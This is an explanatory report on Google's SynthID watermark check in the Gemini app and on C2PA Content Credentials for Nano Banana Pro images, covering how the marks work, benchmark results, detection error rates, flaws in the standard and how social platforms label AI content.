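# Google's SynthID Check in the Gemini App and Content Credentials in Nano Banana Pro (November 2025)

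## What Google announced and what it has since delivered

On 20 November 2025, Google released Nano Banana Pro, a model that makes and edits images from written instructions. The same day, it added an image check to the Gemini app, its AI chatbot. A user uploads a picture and asks whether Google's AI made or edited it, and the app looks for SynthID, an invisible marker that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, introduced in 2023. Google also began attaching a second marker, Content Credentials, to the new model's images. Both markers help establish provenance, meaning where content came from and how it was changed.

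### Two ways of marking an image

A watermark here means a signal embedded in an image's pixels. Software changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector can later detect the pattern. The signal can survive copying, such as by screenshot, because the copy has nearly the same pixels.

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as the date and camera model. Content Credentials are metadata with a cryptographic signature that lets software confirm who issued them. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google. A credential can hold far more information than a watermark, including which tool made the file and how it was later edited. It can also provide evidence that a photograph is real. Google's Pixel 10 phone adds a credential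 when it takes a picture, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026).

Metadata is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. OpenAI now uses both metadata and a watermark, because the watermark may survive when the metadata is lost, and the metadata gives more information when it is intact.

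Both methods look for a mark that the maker of the tool chose to leave, not for signs in the picture that it is artificial, so finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none. Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI was involved. An image with no detected watermark may be a photograph, the output of a generator whose maker never adopted SynthID, or a Google image that has lost its mark. Rijo (2026) likewise notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean scan cannot prove that a person made the file. OpenAI's checking tool draws no conclusion when it finds neither mark.

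This is why whether Google's AI made an image is a separate question from whether any AI did. A watermark check can often confirm that Google's AI made an image. It can confirm that another AI made it only if that AI's maker took part in the scheme, and it cannot rule out Google's AI or any other with certainty.

### The announcement, claim by claim

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, and Laurie Richardson, the vice president who runs trust and safety at Google, first announced the check in a short post, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). Their main claim was that anyone could now use the app to verify whether Google AI had generated or edited an image. They offered two sample questions for users to type, "Was this created with Google AI?" and "Is this AI-generated?" Most people want an answer to the second, which is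 broader than the watermark can settle, so whether users are misled depends on how well the chatbot explains that limit.

Kohli and Richardson also wrote that Gemini would look for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" to give a response with more context. The answer therefore combines the detector's result with the language model's interpretation of the picture and the question. They did not explain what the reasoning would draw on, or how a user could tell it apart from the detector's finding. This omission matters because a model's opinion on whether a picture looks artificial is a guess, which a watermark is meant to make unnecessary.

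The third claim was one of scale: SynthID had marked more than 20 billion pieces of AI-generated content since 2023.

The fourth concerned C2PA metadata, which Google would start embedding that week in Nano Banana Pro images made in the Gemini app, Vertex AI (Google's cloud platform for businesses that build on its models) and Google Ads. Google's launch post, *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, lists other products that would also get the model: Search, NotebookLM, Slides, Vids, the Gemini API, AI Studio, Antigravity and Flow. Kohli and Richardson promised to extend the metadata to more products "in the coming months", but at launch, whether an image carried a signed record depended on where the user made it. The Gemini app's check could not read these records for the first six months.

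Kohli and Richardson did not present the feature as a general detector of AI images, and they did not write that an image without a watermark is genuine. They also did not promise that the watermark would survive particular edits or a deliberate attempt to remove it.

They also didn't give the detector's true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked images it finds, or its false positive rate, the share of unmarked images it wrongly flags. Even a false positive rate of one in a thousand (a made-up figure) would produce a thousand wrong flags in a million checks of unmarked photographs.

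### The visible mark

Google put an invisible SynthID watermark on everyone's images. It also stamped images from the Gemini app with a small visible sparkle, the Gemini logo. In the launch post, Google said it would keep the sparkle for free users and AI Pro subscribers. It removed the sparkle for subscribers to the more expensive AI Ultra plan and for users of AI Studio, its developer tool, saying that professional work needs "a clean visual canvas".

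That arrangement lasted nine months. In July 2026 Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who runs the Gemini app, asked users for their biggest complaints, and removing the sparkle was among the ten most common requests, according to Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026). On 14 August Google began rolling out a switch that lets users hide the visible mark on images, videos and songs, except in countries where the law requires it. The invisible watermark and the C2PA metadata remain, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media* (2026). TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) quotes Woodward describing the change as "striking a balance here between creative control and safety".

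Anyone determined to deceive could crop out the sparkle or paint over it. Still, it was the only one of the three marks that people could see without a tool, and it reached those who had no reason to be suspicious. With the sparkle switched off, viewers have to be suspicious enough to check the image.

### What the model card leaves out

A model card is a developer's description of a model, its test results and its limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro under its formal name, does not mention SynthID, watermarking, C2PA or provenance. Its list of risk mitigations runs from dataset filtering to "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" and does not include marking the output. For several topics it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the card for the underlying model, which does not cover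 marking or provenance either.

Google stated in a post for developers, *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, that every image created or edited with the model carries SynthID. Google DeepMind's model card was the natural place to publish how well the watermarking works, but it omits the subject. It does report human preference scores in 16 categories, including chart editing and doodle editing, with margins of error. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's card for the successor model Nano Banana 2, also omits how well the watermarking works.

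### Promises and delivery

Google has kept most of the promises it made in November 2025, though some took half a year.

| Promise | Made on | Timing promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for video and audio in the Gemini app | 20 November 2025 | "soon" | By 26 February 2026 |
| Check in languages other than English | 20 November 2025 | "soon" | By 26 February 2026 |
| Check in Google Search | 20 November 2025 | "soon" | 19 May 2026 |
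| Reading Content Credentials, including those from other companies | 20 November 2025 | "over time" | 19 May 2026, in the Gemini app |
| Content Credentials on more Google products | 20 November 2025 | "coming months" | By August 2026, on images, videos and music from Gemini |
| Check in the Chrome browser | 19 May 2026 | "coming weeks" | May 2026 |

When Google launched video checks, it said users could upload files of up to 100 megabytes and 90 seconds, and that the detector would scan picture and sound separately. The result can show where the SynthID mark is, for instance in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds but nowhere in the visuals. This is useful for a real clip with a synthetic voice laid over it. At the same time, Google opened image and video checks in every language and country that the app supports. Raisinghani (2026) reported in *Nano Banana 2*, the post that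 introduced the successor model, that users had run checks on images, video and audio by 26 February 2026. Nano Banana 2 replaced Nano Banana Pro as the app's standard image model that day, though subscribers on the Pro and Ultra plans could still choose the older one.

Google took the larger step on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, when it added the SynthID check to Search through Lens (search by image), AI Mode (search by conversation) and Circle to Search, according to its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* confirmed that the check was live in Lens and AI Mode. Chrome followed quickly. A writer at Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that Gemini in Chrome could now look for SynthID and rebuilt an image-analysis tool around it.

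Also on 19 May, the Gemini app began reading Content Credentials. This widened what the app could check, because a credential can come from any company that follows the standard and can identify an unaltered camera original as well as something made with AI. EBU Spotlight, a service of the European Broadcasting Union, now lists the feature in its guide for journalists. Google promised to add Content Credentials checks to Search and Chrome "in the coming months".

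In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a separate web portal for checking files, which Google then tested with journalists and other media professionals. A year later, Kohli told The Verge that Google had dropped its plans for a dedicated portal (The Verge Today, *Google synthid c2pa content credentials expansion*, 2026). But on 7 October 2026 Google opened one to everybody (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026), so users can now check a file for the watermark without asking a chatbot.

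### Other companies adopt SynthID

In November 2025 the check covered Google's own output. How much more it can cover depends on how many other developers apply the same watermark. Google's chief executive acknowledged this on stage in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), saying that the approach "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark". Nvidia had joined in 2025, applying the watermark to video from its Cosmos models. At I/O Pichai announced OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as new partners.

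OpenAI's adoption matters most because so many people make images with ChatGPT. OpenAI began watermarking images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its programming interface in May 2026, and extended the watermark to supported audio on 31 July. At launch, its public checking tool recognised only OpenAI's content, so someone with an image of unknown origin had to try both Google's tool and OpenAI's. The portal that Google opened in October reduces the need for separate checks. Simons says it can detect marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow soon. The list does not include ElevenLabs, which Google had named as an adopter in May.

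Finding a watermark therefore no longer necessarily means that Google's tools made the content, but failing to find one means almost the same as before. Voss (2026) notes in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that the detector identifies only media that Google and its partners have watermarked, so anyone who wants to deceive can use a generator from outside that group.

### What the totals count

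Google has published a series of growing totals for SynthID, but the units change too often for the totals to show a trend. In May 2025 the figure was 10 billion pieces of content, according to the history in Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*. Google DeepMind's October 2025 paper on the image version also gave a figure of ten billion, but for images and video frames only. A one-minute clip at 24 frames a second is one video or 1,440 frames, so the matching figures do not show that growth had stopped. The November 2025 figure was 20 billion "pieces of content", a vaguer unit because SynthID also marks audio and text.

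At I/O in May 2026, Google counted 100 billion images and videos, and listed 60,000 years of audio separately. If November's figure for "pieces of content" covered all types of media, images and videos alone had grown about fivefold or more in six months. That is plausible, because Pichai said the Nano Banana models had produced more than 50 billion images by then. The latest figure is 180 billion, from October 2026. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) uses "images and videos" in the headline but "pieces of content" in the text, and attributes the total to Google's partners as well as Google's own products.

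Raisinghani reported over 20 million checks in the Gemini app by 26 February 2026, and Google reported 50 million by 19 May. The average rose from roughly 200,000 checks a day before the February report to 370,000 a day between the two reports, in an app with more than 900 million monthly users. Voss writes that the detector was handling over a million requests a day by October, but that figure covers all of Google's services, so it isn't directly comparable. None of these figures measures how many of the files carried a watermark or how often the answer was right.

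## How the SynthID watermark is added and detected

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Google DeepMind team that built the image watermark, is the fullest public account of it. One neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark to a finished image. A second, the decoder, gives any image a higher score the more strongly its pixels suggest a watermark, and software reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. The paper explains the design of the system that marks Google's own images, but its test results are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies.

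### Marking a finished image

The encoder runs only after the image generator has finished. Its pattern of pixel changes depends on the image, which makes it harder to copy a watermark from one image to another.

SynthID adds its watermark after an image is generated, which always reduces quality slightly. Other researchers build the watermark into the generation process, and some of their methods don't reduce quality at all. Google accepted the loss because a watermark added afterwards works with any generator, so one detector can cover all of them. A watermark tied to a particular model would need its own detector, or a combined detector that Google would have to retrain as models changed. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) announced the first version, which covered only Imagen and was available to a limited number of cloud customers. The same approach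 now covers Nano Banana Pro and generators from other companies.

Speed also influenced the design. The encoder has to wait for the complete image, and the team aims to add less than 10% to the user's wait. Detection has to be faster still, because the team expects social networks and search engines to scan most of the images people share, which would mean far more checks than new images.

Google has said that it marks every Nano Banana Pro image, but Gowal and colleagues describe an option to leave some images unmarked, such as those that are almost a single colour, where even tiny changes show. They don't state whether Google's products use it. Google acknowledged a similar gap for edited photographs in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), a post about an editing tool in Google Photos. The company warned that some AI edits, such as a new colour for a small flower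 in the background, may be too small to label and detect.

### Training the encoder and decoder

Google DeepMind trains the two networks to do well on images that people have edited in ordinary ways. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X,\ \tau\sim P_T}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

The symbols mean the following:

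- $x$ is an image, drawn at random from $P_X$, the range of images that the system should handle.
- $f$ is the encoder, so $f(x)$ is the watermarked copy.
- $\tau$ is a random edit, such as a crop or a change of brightness, drawn from $P_T$, a collection of edits that leave the content of the picture intact.
- $g$ is the decoder. The right answer is $+1$ for a watermarked image and $-1$ for an unmarked one.
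- $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all those images and edits, and $\min_{f,g}$ means that training searches for the encoder and decoder with the lowest average penalty.
- $d$ measures how different two images look to a person, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed.

Training edits a watermarked copy of an image and penalises the networks if the decoder misses the watermark. It also edits the unmarked original and penalises them if the decoder reports a watermark. Without the unmarked original, a decoder that flagged every image would get a perfect score.

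The formula optimizes average performance over random edits, but someone trying to defeat the watermark would choose edits deliberately. Gowal and colleagues say that training against the worst possible edit remains a largely unsolved problem. They therefore aim to make attacks difficult and expensive, and concede that perfect security is impossible.

The limit on visible change, $\epsilon$, is also hard to apply because no formula for $d$ matches human eyesight. The researchers found that standard measures of image similarity could miss obvious flaws, especially small ones, so they had people check the images. During development, team members viewed an original and its watermarked copy side by side and guessed which was which. The team wanted them to be right only about half the time, as they would be by chance. Outside raters had the more realistic task of looking at one image at a time,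 with or without a watermark, and searching for flaws.

Watermarking involves a three-way trade-off between robustness, image quality and the amount of information in the watermark. Larger pixel changes survive more editing and can carry more information, but people are more likely to see them. Plain images make the trade-off worse because they have little texture to hide the changes. In Google's tests, StegaStamp, an older method from outside Google, withstood noise and compression almost perfectly but left the most visible flaws of any method.

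### The payload

A watermark can also carry a message, which Gowal and colleagues call the payload. The payload is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that the encoder hides in the image and the decoder tries to read back. SynthID-O has room for 136 bits. The payload can record which model or which company's customer made an image, which has become more useful now that OpenAI and others apply SynthID.

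SynthID has a separate score for whether an image contains a watermark, whereas many other systems read the payload and report a watermark if enough bits match an expected code. The separate score helps when an image is badly damaged. In the hardest of Google's tests, which combined several edits at full strength, it detected 98.06% of watermarks, compared with about 92% for matching the payload.

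Reading the watermark's message is harder than detecting the watermark. In that same test, the decoder got 89.46% of the bits right, which means about 14 of the 136 bits were wrong in an average image. The researchers didn't use error correction, which adds spare bits so that software can repair mistakes, but a real product could. Still, a detector may find a SynthID watermark in an image without being able to identify whose it is.

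### From a score to an answer

The detector reports a watermark when an image's score reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of unmarked images wrongly flagged), but it also lowers the true positive rate, because some damaged watermarks score too low. Gowal and colleagues use a single threshold for all kinds of edits because the detector has no record of how an unknown image was edited. They criticise earlier research for testing each kind of edit with its own threshold, which makes the results look better than they would be in use.

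They choose the threshold by comparison with known examples. The team keeps a set of unmarked images out of training and runs the decoder on them. For a new image, it calculates a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked examples that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of unmarked examples}}$$

If there are 999 unmarked examples and a new image scores higher than all of them, its p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. A detector that flags only images with a p-value of 0.1% or less should wrongly flag at most one unmarked image in a thousand. This holds only if the examples resemble the images people upload, so the team can update the examples when people start uploading different kinds of images.

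A similar calculation with watermarked examples shows whether a score is too low for a watermarked image. Together, the two calculations allow three answers. The detector can report a watermark when the score would be very unusual for an unmarked image, report none when it would be very unusual for a watermarked one, and abstain when it would be unremarkable for either. Abstaining makes sense for a heavily compressed copy, for example, where a yes or no would be a guess. The paper does not give the threshold used by the detector in Google's products or how often that detector abstains.

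Google can change the decoder and its threshold at any time, but changing the encoder doesn't update the watermarks in existing images. The detector therefore has to recognise every version of the watermark that Google has released, and any weakness in an old version remains in the images that carry it.

### Google's benchmark

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O against seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. They applied 30 common edits, including rotations, flips, colour filters, compression, noise and added text or logos. They ran the test once with the strength of each edit chosen at random within a set range, and once with every edit at its harshest setting. They set each method's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest edits, then counted how many watermarks each method detected.

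The strongest competitor overall was WAM (Watermark Anything), an open-source method from Meta.

| Edits | SynthID-O found | WAM found |
|---|---|---|
| All edits, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All edits, harshest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Noise, harshest setting | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Rotations and other spatial changes, harshest setting | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combinations of edits, harshest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% |

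SynthID-O missed about 2 in 10,000 watermarks after edits of random strength, 28 after edits at the harshest settings, and nearly 200 after combinations of the harshest edits. The team also collected 10,000 ratings per method of AI-generated images, half of them watermarked, and found that SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws.

These are very good results, but Google tested its own product and chose the edits. StegaStamp found every watermark under the harshest noise but only about 15% after the harshest spatial changes, so it would have ranked much higher in a benchmark with fewer rotations and crops. The researchers defend their list because anyone can make such edits on a phone, and because earlier studies left out simple ones such as flips. That is a fair argument, but Google DeepMind developed SynthID with those edits in mind and some rivals' developers did not, which probably explains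 part of the gap.

The paper's appendix repeats the test at other image sizes. When the photographs kept their original dimensions, which were mostly smaller, SynthID-O still found over 97% of watermarks under the harshest edits. The larger limitation is that SynthID-O is not the version in Google's own products. The deployed version may well perform similarly, but the paper doesn't give a true or false positive rate for it.

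### Tests outside Google

The best public example of the watermark surviving ordinary use is a fake photograph of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, which spread widely in summer 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that people had taken screenshots of the image and shared them on several platforms. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that Snopes fact-checkers still found a SynthID watermark in the image.

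The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent results in January when it asked Gemini about an image, posted by the White House, of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong apparently crying during her arrest. Gemini reported that Google AI had probably made or altered all or part of two files, and described another version, posted by the official Kristi Noem, as apparently the original photograph. Google confirmed that SynthID had found a watermark, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said that she had not cried. Later checks contradicted Gemini's first answer. The chatbot can introduce errors of its own, so such a contradiction does not necessarily mean that the watermark failed. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when users asked about several files in one conversation, Gemini repeated the result for the first file. Google said it had fixed this fault by 16 July.

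EBU Spotlight found that the detector missed a Google AI image when someone had photographed it on a screen. Such a photograph changes the angle, lighting and colours together, and adds the camera's own processing. SynthID-O also did worst on combinations of edits in Google's benchmark, though it still found 98% of the watermarks in that test. EBU Spotlight gives no count of attempts, so its result shows that this kind of failure happens but not how often. The failure is worrying because photographing a screen takes no skill and people do it without meaning to hide anything.

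Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS ran a broader test of thirteen AI companies, including Google, in August 2026, after new laws in California and the European Union required public detectors. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

False positives are harder to study, since the tester has to be sure that an image is real. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five images shared by politicians that Google's tool labelled as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Their denials are weak evidence by themselves, because the person posting a photograph may not know that a colleague retouched it, and SynthID also marks real photographs edited with Google's AI. But Google updated the detector after the investigation,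 which suggests that at least some of the flags were mistakes. Five cases aren't enough to calculate a false positive rate without the number of genuine images that the tool handled correctly, but they do show that wrong flags can affect people for whom the accusation is damaging.

Developers have also published tools that they claim can remove the watermark. Google denied that one of these tools worked as claimed, and according to the website AI Productivity, neither side had produced a rigorous independent test.

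### What the rates mean for 1,000 uploads

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 uploaded images, 200 come from Google's AI, 300 come from AI tools that don't use SynthID, and 500 are real photographs. This example uses SynthID-O's rates under the harshest edits, a true positive rate of 99.72% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Source | Uploads | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI | 200 | 199.4 | 0.6 |
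| Other AI, no watermark | 300 | 0.3 | 299.7 |
| Real photographs | 500 | 0.5 | 499.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200.2 | 799.8 |

The detector flags about 200 images, on average fewer than one of them wrongly. About 300 of the 800 unflagged images are AI-generated, so a user who treats "no watermark found" as "real" would be wrong for about 37.5% of them.

A better detector would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave 300 AI images among 800 unflagged ones, or 37.5%. A much worse detector would also make little difference here. If rough handling of the images cut the true positive rate to 80%, the AI share of unflagged images would rise only to about 40%.

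The reliability of a positive result depends more on the mix of images being checked. Suppose a picture desk handles mostly genuine press photographs, and only 2 images in 1,000 come from Google's AI. At the same false positive rate, the detector would flag those two and, on average, wrongly flag one other, so a third of its flags would be mistakes.

Wider adoption of SynthID would reduce the number of unflagged AI images more than a better detector would. If 100 of the 300 unmarked images in the example had come from companies that use SynthID, the AI share of unflagged images would fall from 37.5% to about 29%. Gowal and colleagues make the same point about their own system, writing that "watermarking in itself does not solve the provenance problem". They want all major AI companies and governments to adopt a set of tools that includes both watermarks and signed metadata.

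## What Content Credentials record and how they are lost

A Content Credential can hold much more information about an image than a SynthID watermark can. It can include the name of the company whose software made the image and a list of later edits, and anyone can check the signature with free software. Its main weakness is that it is stored alongside the picture in the file, so it is lost whenever someone copies only the picture.

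### How software makes and checks a credential

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls a single signed record a manifest. A camera, editing program or AI service builds one in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as what device or program created it and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's bytes. If anyone changes even one of those bytes, the same calculation gives a different string. The hash ties the manifest to that particular file.
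3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, in a document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.

The software then normally embeds the manifest in the file. If someone edits the image in a program that follows the standard, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one, so the file accumulates a history.

A program called a validator checks the credentials. It verifies the signature with the signer's public key, which comes with a certificate in which an outside authority vouches for the key's owner. It looks for that authority on the C2PA Trust List, which names the authorities that issue certificates, not the individual camera makers and AI companies that sign images. It then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

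Certificates expire, so the signer can add a timestamp from an independent service to show that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. According to C2PA, a timestamp lets validators check the signature indefinitely.

### The Nano Banana Pro credential

Google Cloud's documentation identifies the signer and the software named in the credential. C2PA's guidance for developers sets the standard wording for the fields that mark an image as AI-generated. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains the vocabulary for the source type and confirms that Gemini uses it.

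| Field | Value for an image made from a text prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Google LLC | Google made these statements |
| App or device | Google Media Processing Services | Google's software produced the file |
| Action | c2pa.created | The file is new, not an existing one opened for editing |
| Digital source type | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model generated the content |

The source type marks the image as AI-generated. The app name alone does not identify Nano Banana Pro, because Google uses the same name for all 21 models on its current list, including video and music generators. In February 2026, the list contained only Nano Banana Pro.

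Few users will see these fields. According to Google's help page for the check, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app condenses them into a summary of how the file was composed and edited and whether AI was involved, under a line such as "Info by Google LLC".

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves who made the statements and that nobody has since changed them or the parts of the file that the hash covers, but not that the statements are true. Google Cloud warns of this, and adds that even an AI-generated image counts as "authentic" if it has a valid record of how it was made. C2PA chose this limit deliberately. Its guiding principles rule out judging whether a record is good or bad, and leave that to the person looking at the image.

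A record can also mislead by leaving something out. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal unrecorded events. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, demonstrated the problem with 500 AI-generated images that carried a watermark from Meta. They attached signed records that mentioned an edit but not the AI origin, an omission they say the standard permits. Each image then passed a signature check with no indication that AI was involved, while a watermark check identified it as AI-generated.

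The researchers signed the records with a certificate they had made themselves, which a validator using C2PA's Trust List would not have trusted. So they showed that the two marks can contradict each other, but not that a stranger could easily get a trusted signature on a misleading record. They propose running both checks and comparing the results, a method that correctly classified all 3,500 of their test images. The Gemini app now runs both checks, but Google's help page explains the results separately and gives no rule for cases where they conflict.

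A missing credential proves nothing by itself, since most older cameras and many current programs never write one, but it is still tempting to treat the absence as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that only such suspicion would deter people from deleting credentials, but that it would be fair only if every image, real or synthetic, carried one. Until then, it would unfairly burden people whose equipment doesn't support the standard. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, also warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can count against a file.

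### Security flaws in the standard

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of C2PA's security. The team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, analysed the specification and tested several validators. They object to how C2PA has combined its cryptographic components, not to the underlying cryptography, and conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

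Their most serious finding concerns stolen or misused keys. When a key is no longer safe, its certificate should be revoked (cancelled before it expires). C2PA makes checking for revocation optional for privacy reasons, and many validators don't do it properly. In one case, the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

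The team also found that an attacker can replace a timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. C2PA also lets software exclude parts of a file from the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photograph's location in one of these unprotected parts. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.

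The credential on an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. This is hard to reconcile with C2PA's statement that signatures can remain checkable indefinitely.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro both incorporate some of the team's suggestions. But Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The specification does not promise that credentials establish the truth of an image, but the researchers object that advocates and promotional material have sometimes implied that they do.

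Most of these flaws matter more for photographs than for Nano Banana Pro images. A forger gains a lot by faking a record that a camera took a picture, but has little reason to fake a record that Google's AI made it. Someone who wants to pass off a Nano Banana Pro image as real can delete the credential.

### Missing records and failed checks

People also delete credentials by accident in ways other than taking screenshots. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that the download button in OpenAI's video app Sora kept the credentials, while right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

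C2PA has designed a way to recover lost manifests. A company can keep a copy in an online repository and find it again through a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint calculated from the picture's content. SynthID-O's 136-bit payload is large enough to hold a reference to such a manifest. But the Gemini app does not support manifests stored outside the file, so this method would not help someone using Google's check.

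Sometimes the credential is still there but the check fails. Google's help page explains the main causes:

- Someone changed the file without updating its record. This includes tampering, but also an innocent crop in a program that doesn't support C2PA.
- The record uses a version of the standard older than 2.2, or comes from a product that is not on C2PA's list of conforming products.
- The program that made the file stored the record remotely.
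- A bug in that program produced a malformed record, which Gemini may detect but be unable to interpret.

An "invalid" credential is weak evidence of deception. C2PA published version 2.2 in May 2025, so a genuine photograph signed before then can fail because of its age. Honestly editing an image in an incompatible program may also trigger an error, but removing the whole record does not, which gives people an incentive to remove it.

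The list of conforming products is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA certifies products largely based on what their makers report, without examining the source code or testing the products.

From November 2025 to May 2026, the Gemini app did not read Content Credentials, even intact ones that Google had attached to Nano Banana Pro images. In February 2026, Google Cloud's documentation directed people to the separate Content Credentials website to inspect them. This mattered little for Google's own images, because the app could check for SynthID instead. It mattered more for ChatGPT images, which had C2PA records but no SynthID watermarks until May 2026, so Gemini could not use the only mark that would have identified them.

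In August 2026 Google released Credentio, free software that developers can use to build their own credential checks. It validates credentials on the user's device, without sending the file to Google. According to *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026), the same code runs in nearly 40 Google products. Google has released nothing comparable for the SynthID image watermark, so checking for one still requires uploading the file to an online service.

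### Whether social platforms keep and show credentials

Most people encounter AI images on social media, where a credential helps only if the platform preserves it or uses it to add a label. In October 2025, journalists posted a Sora video with a valid credential to eight platforms, using the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, in a description they had to click to open. The test used only one video, but the results suggest that removal was normal practice.

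Christa Muldoon, a spokesperson for YouTube's owner, Google, responded that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, who chairs C2PA, said that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep improving its methods.

Indicator ran a larger test that month of whether platforms labelled AI content. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that platforms displayed the data inconsistently and said many read it for internal purposes without showing it to users.

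By March 2026 the results were better but still poor. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Indicator also found that Google had become more consistent about attaching C2PA metadata, so the platforms had more metadata to read than in October.

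The two leaders, LinkedIn and Pinterest, each reached 67% but missed different companies' content. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, whose tools used an older kind of metadata. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but missed Google's. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could not interpret Google's more complex records. A Google image could therefore have an intact, accurate credential and still appear on Pinterest without a label.

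These tests measure different things, because a platform can read a credential, add a label and then remove the credential from the copy that other people download. The label helps viewers on that platform, but anyone who saves the image and uploads it to Gemini no longer has the signed record. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, YouTube now adds AI labels automatically when it finds SynthID or C2PA signals, and uploaders cannot change those labels.

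### How the two marks compare

| | SynthID watermark | Content Credential |
|---|---|---|
| What it can record | That a company using SynthID made or edited the content, plus a short code | Who signed the record, which tools made the file, how it was edited and whether AI was involved |
| After a screenshot | Usually still detectable | Gone |
| After editing in a program without C2PA support | Usually still detectable | Gone or invalid |
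| Who can read it | Users of online checks run by Google or its partners | Anyone with a compatible validator, even offline |
| Can it support a claim that a photograph is real? | No | Yes, if the camera signed it |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends credentials as one layer of protection alongside watermarks and other records. Investigators can also compare an image's credentials with its watermark to find contradictions, such as a signed history that mentions only a camera when the pixels contain an AI watermark.

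### The EU's two-layer rule

European law has made this advice close to a requirement. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. PPC Land reports that the obligation took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

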